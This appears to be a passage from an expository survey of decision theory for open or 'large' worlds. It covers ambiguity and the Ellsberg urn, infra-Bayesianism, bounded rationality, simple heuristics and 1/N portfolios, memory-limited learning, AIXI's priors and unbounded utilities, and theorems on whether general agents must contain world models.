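The standard illustration is an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg. It contains 90 balls, 30 red and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Suppose a bet pays $30 if a ball drawn from the urn is the colour the gambler chose, and each extra dollar is worth the same to the gambler.

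| Bet | Lowest average payoff | Highest average payoff | Value with equal weights | Value with weight 2/3 on the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Blue | $0 | $20 | $10 | $6.67 |
| Red or yellow | $10 | $30 | $20 | $16.67 |
| Blue or yellow | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

A gambler who looks only at the worst case prefers red to blue, because $10 is more than $0. She also prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", because $20 is more than $10. No single probability of blue is consistent with both choices, since the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

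These choices break the sure-thing principle. Red and blue both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Changing that payoff to $30 for both bets turns the first pair into the second, and the gambler's preference reverses. Gilboa and colleagues admit that this looks irrational, but they argue that acting on invented probabilities is irrational too, so an agent without evidence may have no perfectly rational option and has to compromise.

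Many people prefer the known odds in experiments with such urns, but it is less clear how far this reflects a stable dislike of unknown odds. Binmore reports that he and two co-workers found very little such dislike when they presented the choice as a small-world problem. The preference seems to depend mainly on whether subjects can suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw.

The last two columns of the table use a less extreme method, which Binmore favours. The agent values a bet by a weighted average of the lower and upper probabilities of the event she is betting on. The gambler in the table is indifferent between red and blue if the weights are equal. She becomes cautious if the lower probability gets more weight, though she still gives blue some value.

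Binmore's method also partly answers the question of where the mechanic's 0.2 should come from. After a surprise, the agent keeps her old probabilities and uses them to set limits on the new event's probability. The lower limit is the probability of the largest old event that fits inside the new one, and the upper limit is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. Suppose a café owner gives rain 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, and then learns that the town sometimes holds a street festival, but only when it is dry. No old event with a positive probability fits inside "festival", so its lower probability is 0. "Dry weather" contains it, so its upper probability is 0.4. If she gives the two limits equal weight, she would value a bet on the festival as if its probability were 0.2.

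The owner's existing beliefs determine the limits but not the weights, and the limits are useless if the festival might take place in any weather, because they are then 0 and 1. Binmore also considers a weighted geometric average, which raises the two probabilities to powers and multiplies the results. He finds it more attractive because it makes the agent cautious automatically and lets her keep using Bayes' rule on the lower and upper probabilities. But this average is zero whenever the lower probability is zero, so the owner would pay nothing for a bet on the festival.

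Worst-case choice has a similar weakness. A range of probabilities can represent how little an agent knows, but a very wide range may not help it choose. If the official allows for every conceivable probability that the vaccine is fatal, the worst case with the vaccine is terrible, and the worst case without it may be just as bad. She needs evidence to narrow the range before she can use the worst case to decide.

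### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, also relies on worst cases. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses about the world are all incomplete. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning, such as the theorems about accumulating evidence, assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely and correctly. An agent that is part of the world can rarely meet this assumption, because a complete model of the world would have to include the agent and would not fit inside it.

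An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave most of the world unspecified because it is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. For example, a delivery robot might have the hypothesis "the bridge is open every morning". The set then contains every distribution under which the bridge is open every morning, whatever the distribution implies about traffic, weather or ferries. Suppose the bridge route always takes an hour when the bridge is open, while the ferry route takes 40 minutes if the ferry runs and all day if it doesn't. The hypothesis guarantees that the bridge route will take an hour in the morning, but it doesn't guarantee that the ferry will run, so on this hypothesis alone the robot takes the bridge.

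If the robot has several such hypotheses, it works out the worst case under each and averages the results, weighted by its prior. This is meant to guarantee that if any of its partial descriptions is true, the robot will in the long run do almost as well as the best policy that relies on that description alone. The robot therefore doesn't need a complete and correct model of the traffic among its hypotheses.

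The robot also needs an unusual learning rule, because if it applied Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and then looked for the new worst case, it might abandon a plan it had been right to adopt. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by also recording how much utility the plan would have earned if events had gone differently.

Even so, one of the partial descriptions has to be true. If the bridge closes for repairs, "the bridge is open every morning" is false, and the guarantee based on it no longer holds. The robot could add the hypothesis "anything may happen", which is always true, but no policy can guarantee much under that hypothesis. A true partial description is much easier to find than a true complete one, but someone or something still has to find one that is informative enough to act on.

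### Counting the cost of thinking

Some problems are hard even when an agent knows all the possibilities. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, compare them to finding the longest straw in a large, untidy pile. Nobody has time to measure every straw, so a sensible person picks some at random until one is long enough.

Subtracting a penalty for the effort of thinking from each option's utility, then maximising the difference, leads to an infinite regress. The new maximisation problem is usually harder than the original, and solving it takes further thought that must be penalised in turn. Ortega and colleagues avoid this regress by imagining an agent that tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it. To an outside observer, its choices look like a trade-off between utility and effort, although the agent never calculated one.

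Their formula for the trade-off contains the cost that Naudé describes for moving away from initial probabilities. The agent starts with a default, which gives each option x a probability Q(x), and moves to new probabilities P(x) that make the following as large as possible:

Σ P(x) × U(x) – (1/α) × Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The left-hand sum is expected utility and the right-hand sum is the cost of leaving the default. The number α shows how much thinking the agent can afford. The best choice of P is

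P(x) = Q(x) × exp(α × U(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When α is 0 the agent keeps its default, and as α grows it settles on the best option.

Suppose the café owner has four possible responses to her poor takings. She usually carries on as before, sometimes cuts prices and occasionally changes the menu. The best response would be to deliver lunches to the offices on the far side of the roadworks, but this has never occurred to her.

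| Response | Utility | Default probability | Probability when α = 1 | Probability when α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0.7 | 0.353 | 0.016 |
| Cut prices | 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.089 |
| Change the menu | 2 | 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.895 |
| Deliver to offices | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can choose with these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an option x at random from its default and accepts it with probability exp(α × (U(x) – U*)), where U* is the utility of the best option it could draw. If it rejects the option, it draws again. With U* equal to 2, the café owner would consider 3.7 options on average when α is 1 and 9 when α is 3.

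This saves no work on such a short list, but it can save a great deal on a long one. Ortega and colleagues tested the method on a million options. The number of options the agent has to inspect depends on how much it demands and what share of the options are good, not on the total number. To set U*, the agent does need to know roughly how good the best option could be.

The formula can also represent caution. Ortega and colleagues allow α to be negative for events that the agent doesn't control and doesn't trust. As α becomes more negative, the value the agent expects falls towards that of the worst possible outcome. The formula therefore covers both ordinary expected utility and worst-case choice, with degrees of distrust in between.

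The office deliveries stay at zero in every column because this formula, like Naudé's, can't add an option that the default leaves out. A designer could avoid this by defining options as sequences of words or basic movements, so that every plan has some chance of being drawn. But if the default gives a plan one chance in a billion, the agent will need about a billion draws to find it. The method therefore suits chess better than Savage's picnic, where its success depends almost entirely on the quality of the default, which the formula takes as given.

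### Simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people in large worlds should often stop trying to optimise. He proposes that they use "fast and frugal" heuristics, which are rules of thumb that need little information or calculation. One of his examples is a fielder running to catch a high ball. The fielder can reach the place where the ball lands by watching it and adjusting his running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He does not need to calculate the ball's path from its speed, spin and the wind.

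Gigerenzer argues that simple rules that ignore most of the data not only save effort but can also give better results than complicated models. A complicated model fitted to limited data picks up accidents of the past along with real patterns, and a simple rule avoids this by leaving most of the data out.

In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins notes that Gigerenzer is fond of a story about Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose investments that give the highest expected return for a given risk. In the story, Markowitz ignored his own method when he invested for his retirement and split the money equally. This rule is called 1/N because each of N assets gets 1/N of the money.

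DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested the equal split against 14 models of optimal investment on seven datasets. The data were monthly returns on groups of assets such as industries, sectors of the American stock market and national share indexes, according to an earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006). The models included Markowitz's original and several refinements, some of them Bayesian, meant to cope with errors in the estimates. The researchers estimated each model on past returns and scored it on later returns.

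None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of returns. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading a strategy requires. The best model by Sharpe ratio minimised the portfolio's estimated variance and ruled out short sales, which are bets that an asset will fall. Even that model did not beat the equal split by a statistically significant margin on any of the seven datasets.

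An extreme example in the 2006 draft shows how optimisation can do harm. Two assets each have an average return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always move together. The right portfolio is half of each. Now suppose the investor estimates the return on the first asset as 9%. With equal volatilities, Markowitz's method gives the assets weights in proportion to these two numbers:

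- first asset: 9 – 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
- second asset: 8 – 0.99 × 9 = –0.91

These sum to 0.17, and dividing by that sum puts 635% of the investor's money in the first asset and –535% in the second. She sells short an amount of the second asset worth more than five times her wealth to buy more of the first. Her true average return is still 8%, but her volatility has risen from about 20% to about 26%. An error of one percentage point has produced an absurd portfolio because the method treats the estimate as exact.

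Larger portfolios need many more estimates. With 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. With 50 assets, the numbers rise to 50 and 1,275. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 250 years of data (3,000 months) for 25 assets, and 500 years (6,000 months) for 50, before it could be expected to beat the equal split. Investors usually use five or ten years. Most of the loss in performance came from errors in the estimated average returns rather than in the covariances.

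*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replies that the fault lies in the estimates, not in optimising. Short, recent samples often give implausible expected returns. The paper reports that optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones when expected returns came from longer samples, or even from simple, plausible assumptions. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) adds that an investor with only modest forecasting ability gains substantially from optimising, and gains more as the number of assets increases.

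The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues also blame the estimates, and they say they use the equal split as a benchmark, not as a recommended strategy. Their analysis favours optimisation when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than the equal one. The two sides disagree mostly about whether investors can get good enough estimates in practice.

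A later replication suggests that the equal split is still hard to beat. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. More strategies beat the equal split than in the original study, but again none did so on every dataset and every measure. On ten American industries plus the market as a whole, Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 on the returns used to fit it, but only 0.06 on other returns, where the equal split had 0.22. On another dataset, with 24 portfolios, Markowitz's method had the higher ratio, 0.42 against 0.19. Longer records reduced trading costs but did not produce a consistent winner, which counts somewhat against Kritzman and colleagues' remedy.

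These results support Gigerenzer's view that more calculation isn't always better, because an agent that calculates expected utilities from a badly estimated model can do worse than one that ignores the estimates. The results are weaker evidence about possibilities that nobody has thought of, because every strategy in the tests chose from the same fixed list of assets. The equal split does give some protection against these, since an investor who divides her money equally among 25 companies loses at most 4% of it if one collapses for a reason nobody foresaw.

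Such a rule also works only for a particular kind of problem. "Divide equally" does not help the café owner decide what to do about the roadworks, and the fielder's rule does not help an investor. An agent that relied on such rules everywhere would need many of them and a way to tell which one fits the situation. In an unfamiliar situation, choosing the right rule may be as hard as building a model.

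### When ignoring possibilities is the best policy

The portfolio studies show that ignoring information can help when data are scarce. Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, shows mathematically that it can also help when memory is scarce, even for an agent that never stops receiving evidence. In his model, the world is in one of N possible states and the agent has M memory settings. After each piece of evidence, the agent can move to another setting, and its current setting is all it knows. Leung calls a world small when N is small relative to M, and big otherwise.

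Suppose a boiler has one of three equally likely faults. Each morning a warning light points to one fault, with probability one half for the true fault and one quarter for each of the others. An engineer who recorded how often the light pointed to each fault would eventually be certain which one the boiler has. A controller with only three memory settings can't keep these counts. If it remembers the latest light and guesses that fault, it is right half of the time, whichever fault the boiler has.

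The controller can do better by ignoring fault 3. Its three settings then form a scale from "fault 1" through "unsure" to "fault 2", and it moves along the scale as the lights for those two faults come on. It rarely leaves either end of the scale, even when a light contradicts that setting, because a single light can be misleading. This controller is right almost 80% of the time if the boiler has fault 1 or 2 and never right if the boiler has fault 3, which gives an average of just over 53%.

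Which plan is better depends on how good the evidence is. The light in the example is twice as likely to point to the true fault as to either of the others. If it were five times as likely, following the latest light would be right 71% of the time, and ignoring the third fault would be right only 64% of the time. The two plans would be right equally often if the light were three times as likely to point to the true fault as to either of the others.

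Leung proves more generally that, for any given problem, an agent with enough memory should ignore nothing, and that its choices come to match those of a perfect Bayesian as its memory grows. When memory is limited, the best states to ignore are those that are unlikely, unimportant or hard to tell apart from others. He suggests that some well-known human errors may be good uses of limited memory. For example, a manager who blames every failure on her colleague, and never considers that her own ability might be low, is leaving out some possibilities so that she can learn more about the rest. But two people who do this can disagree for ever, even if they see the same endless stream of evidence.

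How much memory an agent needs also depends on what it stores. If evidence comes in ten kinds, an agent with 1,000 memory states that records exactly what it saw can hold only the last three items. Leung's mechanism instead considers one explanation at a time and keeps a rough tally of how strongly the evidence favours it. The memory this requires does not grow with the variety of the evidence.

Leung uses "big" differently from Savage, however. Leung's worlds are big because they have more states than the agent can keep track of, but somebody has listed all the states beforehand, along with how likely each kind of evidence is in each state. The best memory system is calculated from that complete list. The boiler controller ignores the third fault because its designer knew about it and judged it not worth the memory, whereas the café owner ignored road closures because she had never thought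 of them.

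## What has been proved about agents meant to do well in every environment?

The café owner would have coped with the road closure if her list had included every possible cause of low takings from the start. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised agent with a list almost that complete. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. Nobody can build it, but it is the purest example of an explicit maximiser meant for every environment, and mathematicians have worked out a good deal about what it would do. Other researchers have proved results about any agent that succeeds at enough tasks, whether or not it maximises utility.

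### AIXI's rule

At each step AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains the rule by which it chooses its action at step k of a life that lasts m steps:

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q] 2^(–ℓ(q))

The square brackets show what each operation runs over, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

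- Each q is a computer program that takes in AIXI's actions and puts out observations and rewards, so each q is one way the world might work. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything AIXI has seen so far, as well as the future it is considering.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(–ℓ(q)) is its weight. These weights are AIXI's prior.
- The bracket rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life.
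- The alternating sums and maxima describe a complete plan. Each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each maximum picks the best action for AIXI to take once it has seen the result.

Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight. An environment whose program is 10 bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight, and one whose program is 20 bits longer gets less than a millionth.

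Suppose AIXI has a green button and a red button, and green has given a reward of 1 on each of the first three presses. Infinitely many programs fit this record, but imagine there are only two. In a 20-bit program, green always gives a reward and red never does. In a 30-bit program, green gives a reward three times, and after that only red does. The shorter program has 1,024/1,025 of the weight, so AIXI presses green again. If green gives no reward this time, the 20-bit program has predicted wrongly and drops out of the sum. The 30-bit program now has all the weight, and AIXI presses red.

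Unlike the café owner, AIXI can recover from its surprise by applying Bayes' rule, because it gave the new explanation some weight from the start. AIXI's list covers every pattern of takings that a program could generate, including the one a road closure produces, even though AIXI starts with no concept of a road. In Savage's terms, AIXI looks before it leaps in every computable world at once. This seems to answer the large-world objection, because it turns the large world into a small one with an infinitely long list of states. AIXI's prior comes from the lengths of programs, so it doesn't depend on anyone's experience of cafés.

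Hutter and Shane Legg later based a definition of intelligence on the same idea. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is its average expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

### How close can a real program get?

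Applying the rule exactly requires knowing what every program outputs, including programs that run forever without producing anything, and no algorithm can determine that in general. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The proof uses a table of AIXI's actions in its first k steps. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the first 44 steps account for more than 99% of the total weight, so an agent that copied AIXI for 44 steps and then acted arbitrarily would lose less than 1% of the range of possible scores. But with ten possible observations at each step, the table would need more than 10⁴³ entries, and nobody could fill it in without already having AIXI.

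Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. The computation still doubles with each bit added to the length limit, and there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes stronger versions, but a computable agent can still be far too slow to use.

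Joel Veness and colleagues published the best-known approximation of AIXI that has been run, in 2011. They replaced the list of all programs with a much smaller class of statistical models, and sampled possible futures instead of adding them all up. Their agent learned several simple games from experience, including noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man, but these are all small worlds. To make the approximation practical, they gave up the complete list of programs, which had made AIXI look like an answer to Savage's problem.

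### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. It therefore generally does not consider worlds in which events depend on its own calculations. For example, if two AIXIs played a game against each other, neither would have the true hypothesis about its opponent.

The formula also places AIXI outside the world it acts on. The program q takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards, but nothing in q can alter how AIXI chooses. Every later maximum in the formula assumes that AIXI will still be picking the best action. Leike and Hutter allow environments that stop producing observations, which can be interpreted as the agent's death, so AIXI can in a sense represent dying, but it cannot represent damage to its processor that leaves it running but choosing badly. People routinely allow for their own judgment being impaired,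 for example when they put off a decision because they are tired.

A computable agent avoids the first difficulty but still cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem with partial hypotheses.

### Priors that experience never corrects

AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments, but how simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it. A program that takes 20 bytes in one language may take 200 in another. This matters little for an agent that only predicts. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that this guarantee does not extend to an agent that acts.

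Their main example is a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, such as "always press green". It includes an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If this environment has 10/11 of the weight, rewards range from 0 to 1, and green gives 0.2 on every press, AIXI values a switch to red at no more than 1/11 × 1, or about 0.09, because it expects no reward after switching if it is in that environment. It therefore presses green forever, even though red would in fact give 1.

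Experience never corrects the mistake, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions as long as AIXI presses green. Only pressing red would distinguish them, and AIXI avoids red because the expected loss is too great. Similarly, a person who firmly believes that everyone who leaves the valley dies will never leave and find out whether it's true.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can bring AIXI's Legg–Hutter score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The score has the same weakness because it also depends on a prior. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where the first action decides between full reward for ever and no reward for ever, the score measures little more than whether the agent guesses that action correctly. Under some priors, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

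AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when the environments include all the computable ones. If another policy ever acts differently from a given policy, some computable environment rewards the given policy from then on and gives the other nothing.

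Nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural prior. This weakens the objection that dogmatic priors are perverse and a sensible designer would not choose one, though Leike and Hutter agree that such priors are unnatural. Requiring the programming language to translate easily into an ordinary one probably wouldn't help, because in the button example the language behind the dogmatic prior needs at most four extra bits to run any program written in the ordinary language. The café owner would run into a similar problem if she gave all her states equal probabilities.

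Some agents avoid this problem. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, threats of future punishment can't stop it, and it succeeds at predicting sequences. A designer can also make an agent explore more than is optimal under its prior, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does. Whatever BayesExp's prior, its average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero in the long run. To achieve this, it must sometimes try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by falling into an inescapable trap, since even the best possible performance there is poor. Exploration therefore suits environments where mistakes can be undone, which excludes much of ordinary life.

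### Unbounded utilities

AIXI's complete list causes a different problem if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose that in the 30-bit program, pressing red gives a reward of 5,000 instead of 1. The program has only 1/1,025 of the weight, but it raises the expected reward for red to 5,000/1,025, or about 4.9, compared with about 1 for green. This unlikely program now determines the choice because its reward grew faster than its weight shrank.

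This can happen again and again, because short programs can describe enormous numbers. At eight bits a character, adding 9^(9^9) to a program costs about 50 bits, which divides its weight by about 10¹⁵. But the number has about 370 million digits. Peter de Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, turns this observation into a theorem. He makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment some probability, and an algorithm can work out a minimum for that probability from the environment's program.
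- The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives.
- Utility has no upper limit, and an algorithm can find perceptions that guarantee as much utility as anyone asks for.

De Blanc then finds infinitely many environments in which probability multiplied by utility is at least 1. The sum of these products does not converge, so the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, the sum includes infinitely many large negative terms as well, and expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot compare policies, since pressing green, pressing red and smashing both buttons all have undefined expected utility.

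The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use a bounded utility function. Leike and Hutter's version of AIXI already has one, because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less. De Blanc also suggests dropping some environments from the list, or letting utility depend on the world instead of the agent's perceptions, though he notes that expected utility may still be undefined for some utility functions that depend on the world. His theorem therefore shows that a designer can't combine AIXI's complete list of environments with just any utility function, but it doesn't rule out utility maximisation in open environments.

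### What a successful agent must have learned

The results about AIXI concern how well a particular method of choosing would perform. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that an agent is good at a wide range of tasks and works out what it must have learned. The paper makes no assumption about how the agent chooses and does not require it to satisfy axioms like Savage's.

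The environment in the theorem is quite simple. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the chance that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent sees the current state in full and does not choose at random. It can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

A basic goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of basic goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

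The agent meets a regret bound if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 – δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent takes for different goals can reconstruct a model of its environment. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

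√( 2P(1 – P) / ((n – 1)(1 – δ)) )

The proof shows how to estimate P from the agent's choices. Suppose each push has a 0.3 chance of opening a sticky door. A tester tells a robot to push the door ten times and gives it a choice of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Before pushing, the robot must light a blue lamp to choose the first goal or a white lamp to choose the second. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect robot therefore lights the white lamp when r is 2 and the blue lamp when r is 3. The tester can infer from that switch that the door opens on between about a quarter and just over a third of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect robot might switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

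For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.71 is no constraint, since a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. But the agent in the right-hand column need only be a tenth as likely to succeed as a perfect one, and even it must have learned its environment quite accurately if it can pursue goals with a thousand steps. The bound is weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may not know whether the event ever happens.

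The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals while its choices give no useful information about the probabilities. The program at the betting kiosk, which made perfect choices with the wrong probability of rain, is a related case. The theorem avoids that problem because the tester sets the goals and measures only the chance of success, so the agent has no hidden values that could offset a wrong probability.

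The theorem assumes success on every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only about n of those goals. In an experiment, the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover a model of the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests that, at least in such a small world, the result doesn't depend heavily on the agent being reliable on every goal.

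In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) drops two of the assumptions. Agents may choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The proof needs this limit because an agent that chose between the lamps by tossing a coin would light the better lamp half the time without knowing anything about the door. The agent may also have an incomplete view of the environment, but then the result depends on how the tester states the goals. The theorem holds if the goals refer to the real state of the world, but if they refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent may know little about the world behind its observations. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

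### Is generality limited by what an agent can learn?

Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Real systems are open, complex and unpredictable, and data about them are limited. Where nobody can learn how a system works, no training method can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks. They add that agents will therefore have to do some of their learning while carrying out tasks, at the speed the world responds to them.

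Like Naudé, Richens and colleagues expect limits in open environments, but they attribute them to the difficulty of learning how the world works, which affects every agent, including people. Naudé attributes the limits to expected utility theory, so a machine built on another theory might avoid them.

Their theorem only partly supports this inference, because it assumes a fixed, finite list of states, which makes its environment a small world in Savage's sense. Richens and colleagues think the constraints are probably even tighter in more realistic environments. That is plausible, but they don't prove it, and Cifuentes's result about observed goals shows that the constraints don't tighten automatically.

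A regret bound is also a very demanding standard. The fielder who keeps his gaze at a constant angle catches the ball without a model of its flight. This is consistent with the theorem because catching balls is one narrow task. The theorem implies that he has an accurate model only if he can also achieve many other goals with the ball, such as making it land in a chosen spot on exactly 30 throws out of 100. People do useful work in many fields without nearly that much control. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information needed to predict its environment, not that the agent uses it to plan.

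### Guarantees that fail on long enough tasks

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent meets a regret bound over goals of every length. Their proof relies on repetition. Suppose a robot is 95% as likely as a perfect agent to fetch a parcel and return to its starting point. It is then about 49% (0.95¹⁴) as likely as a perfect agent to do so 14 times in a row, and only about 1% as likely to do so 90 times in a row. With enough parcels, the robot's performance relative to a perfect agent will fall below any minimum the designer promises.

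Lu and colleagues prove their result only for agents without memory, which choose each action from the current state and the goal alone and never at random, though they sometimes describe it as covering any imperfect agent. A robot without memory cannot count the parcels it has fetched unless the count is visible around it, and it cannot learn from dropping one. Memory could make a large difference. A robot that did worse than a perfect one only on its first parcel, and then learned from its mistake, would still be 95% as likely as the perfect one to succeed after 90 parcels. The proof also lets the goals grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a good guarantee for an imperfect agent on tasks of up to 50 steps.

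Lu and colleagues suggest certifying an agent for parts of its environment instead of all of it. Their test checks one transition at a time, such as whether turning a key opens a door, and certifies that transition if the agent's choices fit the true probability closely enough. For certified transitions, they prove a bound on the agent's error that shrinks roughly as 1/n when δ is small, faster than the 1/√n rate in Richens and colleagues' bound. In one of their experiments, at n = 100, the new bound was 0.67 percentage points and the older one was 5.31.

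They also tested the idea in a maze with 625 positions, using an agent that knew only parts of the maze well. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often went round in circles. An average score across both tasks would have hidden this difference. However, the tester must know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them, so the test suits a simulator or a well-documented website better than an open environment.

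### The big world hypothesis

Lu and colleagues build on the "big world hypothesis", which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024. The hypothesis is that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, which can neither observe all of it nor store the right action for every situation. The agent must therefore rely on approximations. Because the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing, it should keep learning for as long as it acts.

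A courier works in a city with 5,000 streets, and her notebook has room for directions to 50. If she fills the notebook once and never changes it, it covers 1% of the city. If she rewrites it whenever she moves to a new district, it can cover nearly every street she needs that day. Constant relearning is the best use of a small notebook, even though the city hasn't changed and she may learn the same street several times. Leung's boiler controller dealt with its small memory by permanently ignoring one fault. The courier can do better because she needs only part of the city at a time.

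AIXI, at the opposite extreme, has unlimited memory and computing power, so it can keep a model of every computable world and never has to discard one to make room for another.

The big world hypothesis is a claim about which problems matter in practice, and nobody has proved it. One reason to doubt it is that an agent can often replace a long list with a short rule. If the city's streets form a numbered grid, the courier needs only one line of her notebook to find any address. A large AI model trained on a lot of text may likewise learn enough general rules to manage in many places it has never seen. Building bigger machines doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because each machine's world also contains all the others. How much an agent has to learn on the job probably varies with the kind of work.

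### Which agents the results cover

The results about AIXI's prior and unbounded utility concern explicit maximisers that spread their probabilities over every computable environment. A program that calculates expected utilities from a short list of states with a bounded utility function avoids de Blanc's problem. A dogmatic prior can still trap it if its list includes suitable threats, since Leike and Hutter's argument extends to other agents that learn by Bayes' rule. Neither result applies to people or machines that don't choose by expected utility, though they may have other faults.

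Richens and colleagues' theorem covers any agent that passes their test, regardless of how it works internally, and leaves open whether such an agent must also have consistent preferences. The big world hypothesis applies to any agent much smaller than its world, including people, and nobody has a regret bound for thousand-step goals in the real world. A plumber does good work in houses she has never seen, but she forgets most of them afterwards and would not know what to do in an operating theatre. A machine could match her without doing well in every environment, since she does not do so either.

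## Are there open-world problems that no algorithm can solve?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible for any system that runs on algorithms. As an example of something living things can do and algorithms cannot, they describe a householder with no spare parts who fixes a leaking ceiling by plugging the hole with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag, held in place with duct tape. None of these things was made to stop leaks. If their conclusion is right, a different decision theory, more data or a faster computer would not help, because the obstacle is computation itself.

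### The uses of an engine block

The argument starts from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with a goal. A step lets a person climb, and a locked door keeps her out. Most objects have far more uses than their makers intended. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can power a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners.

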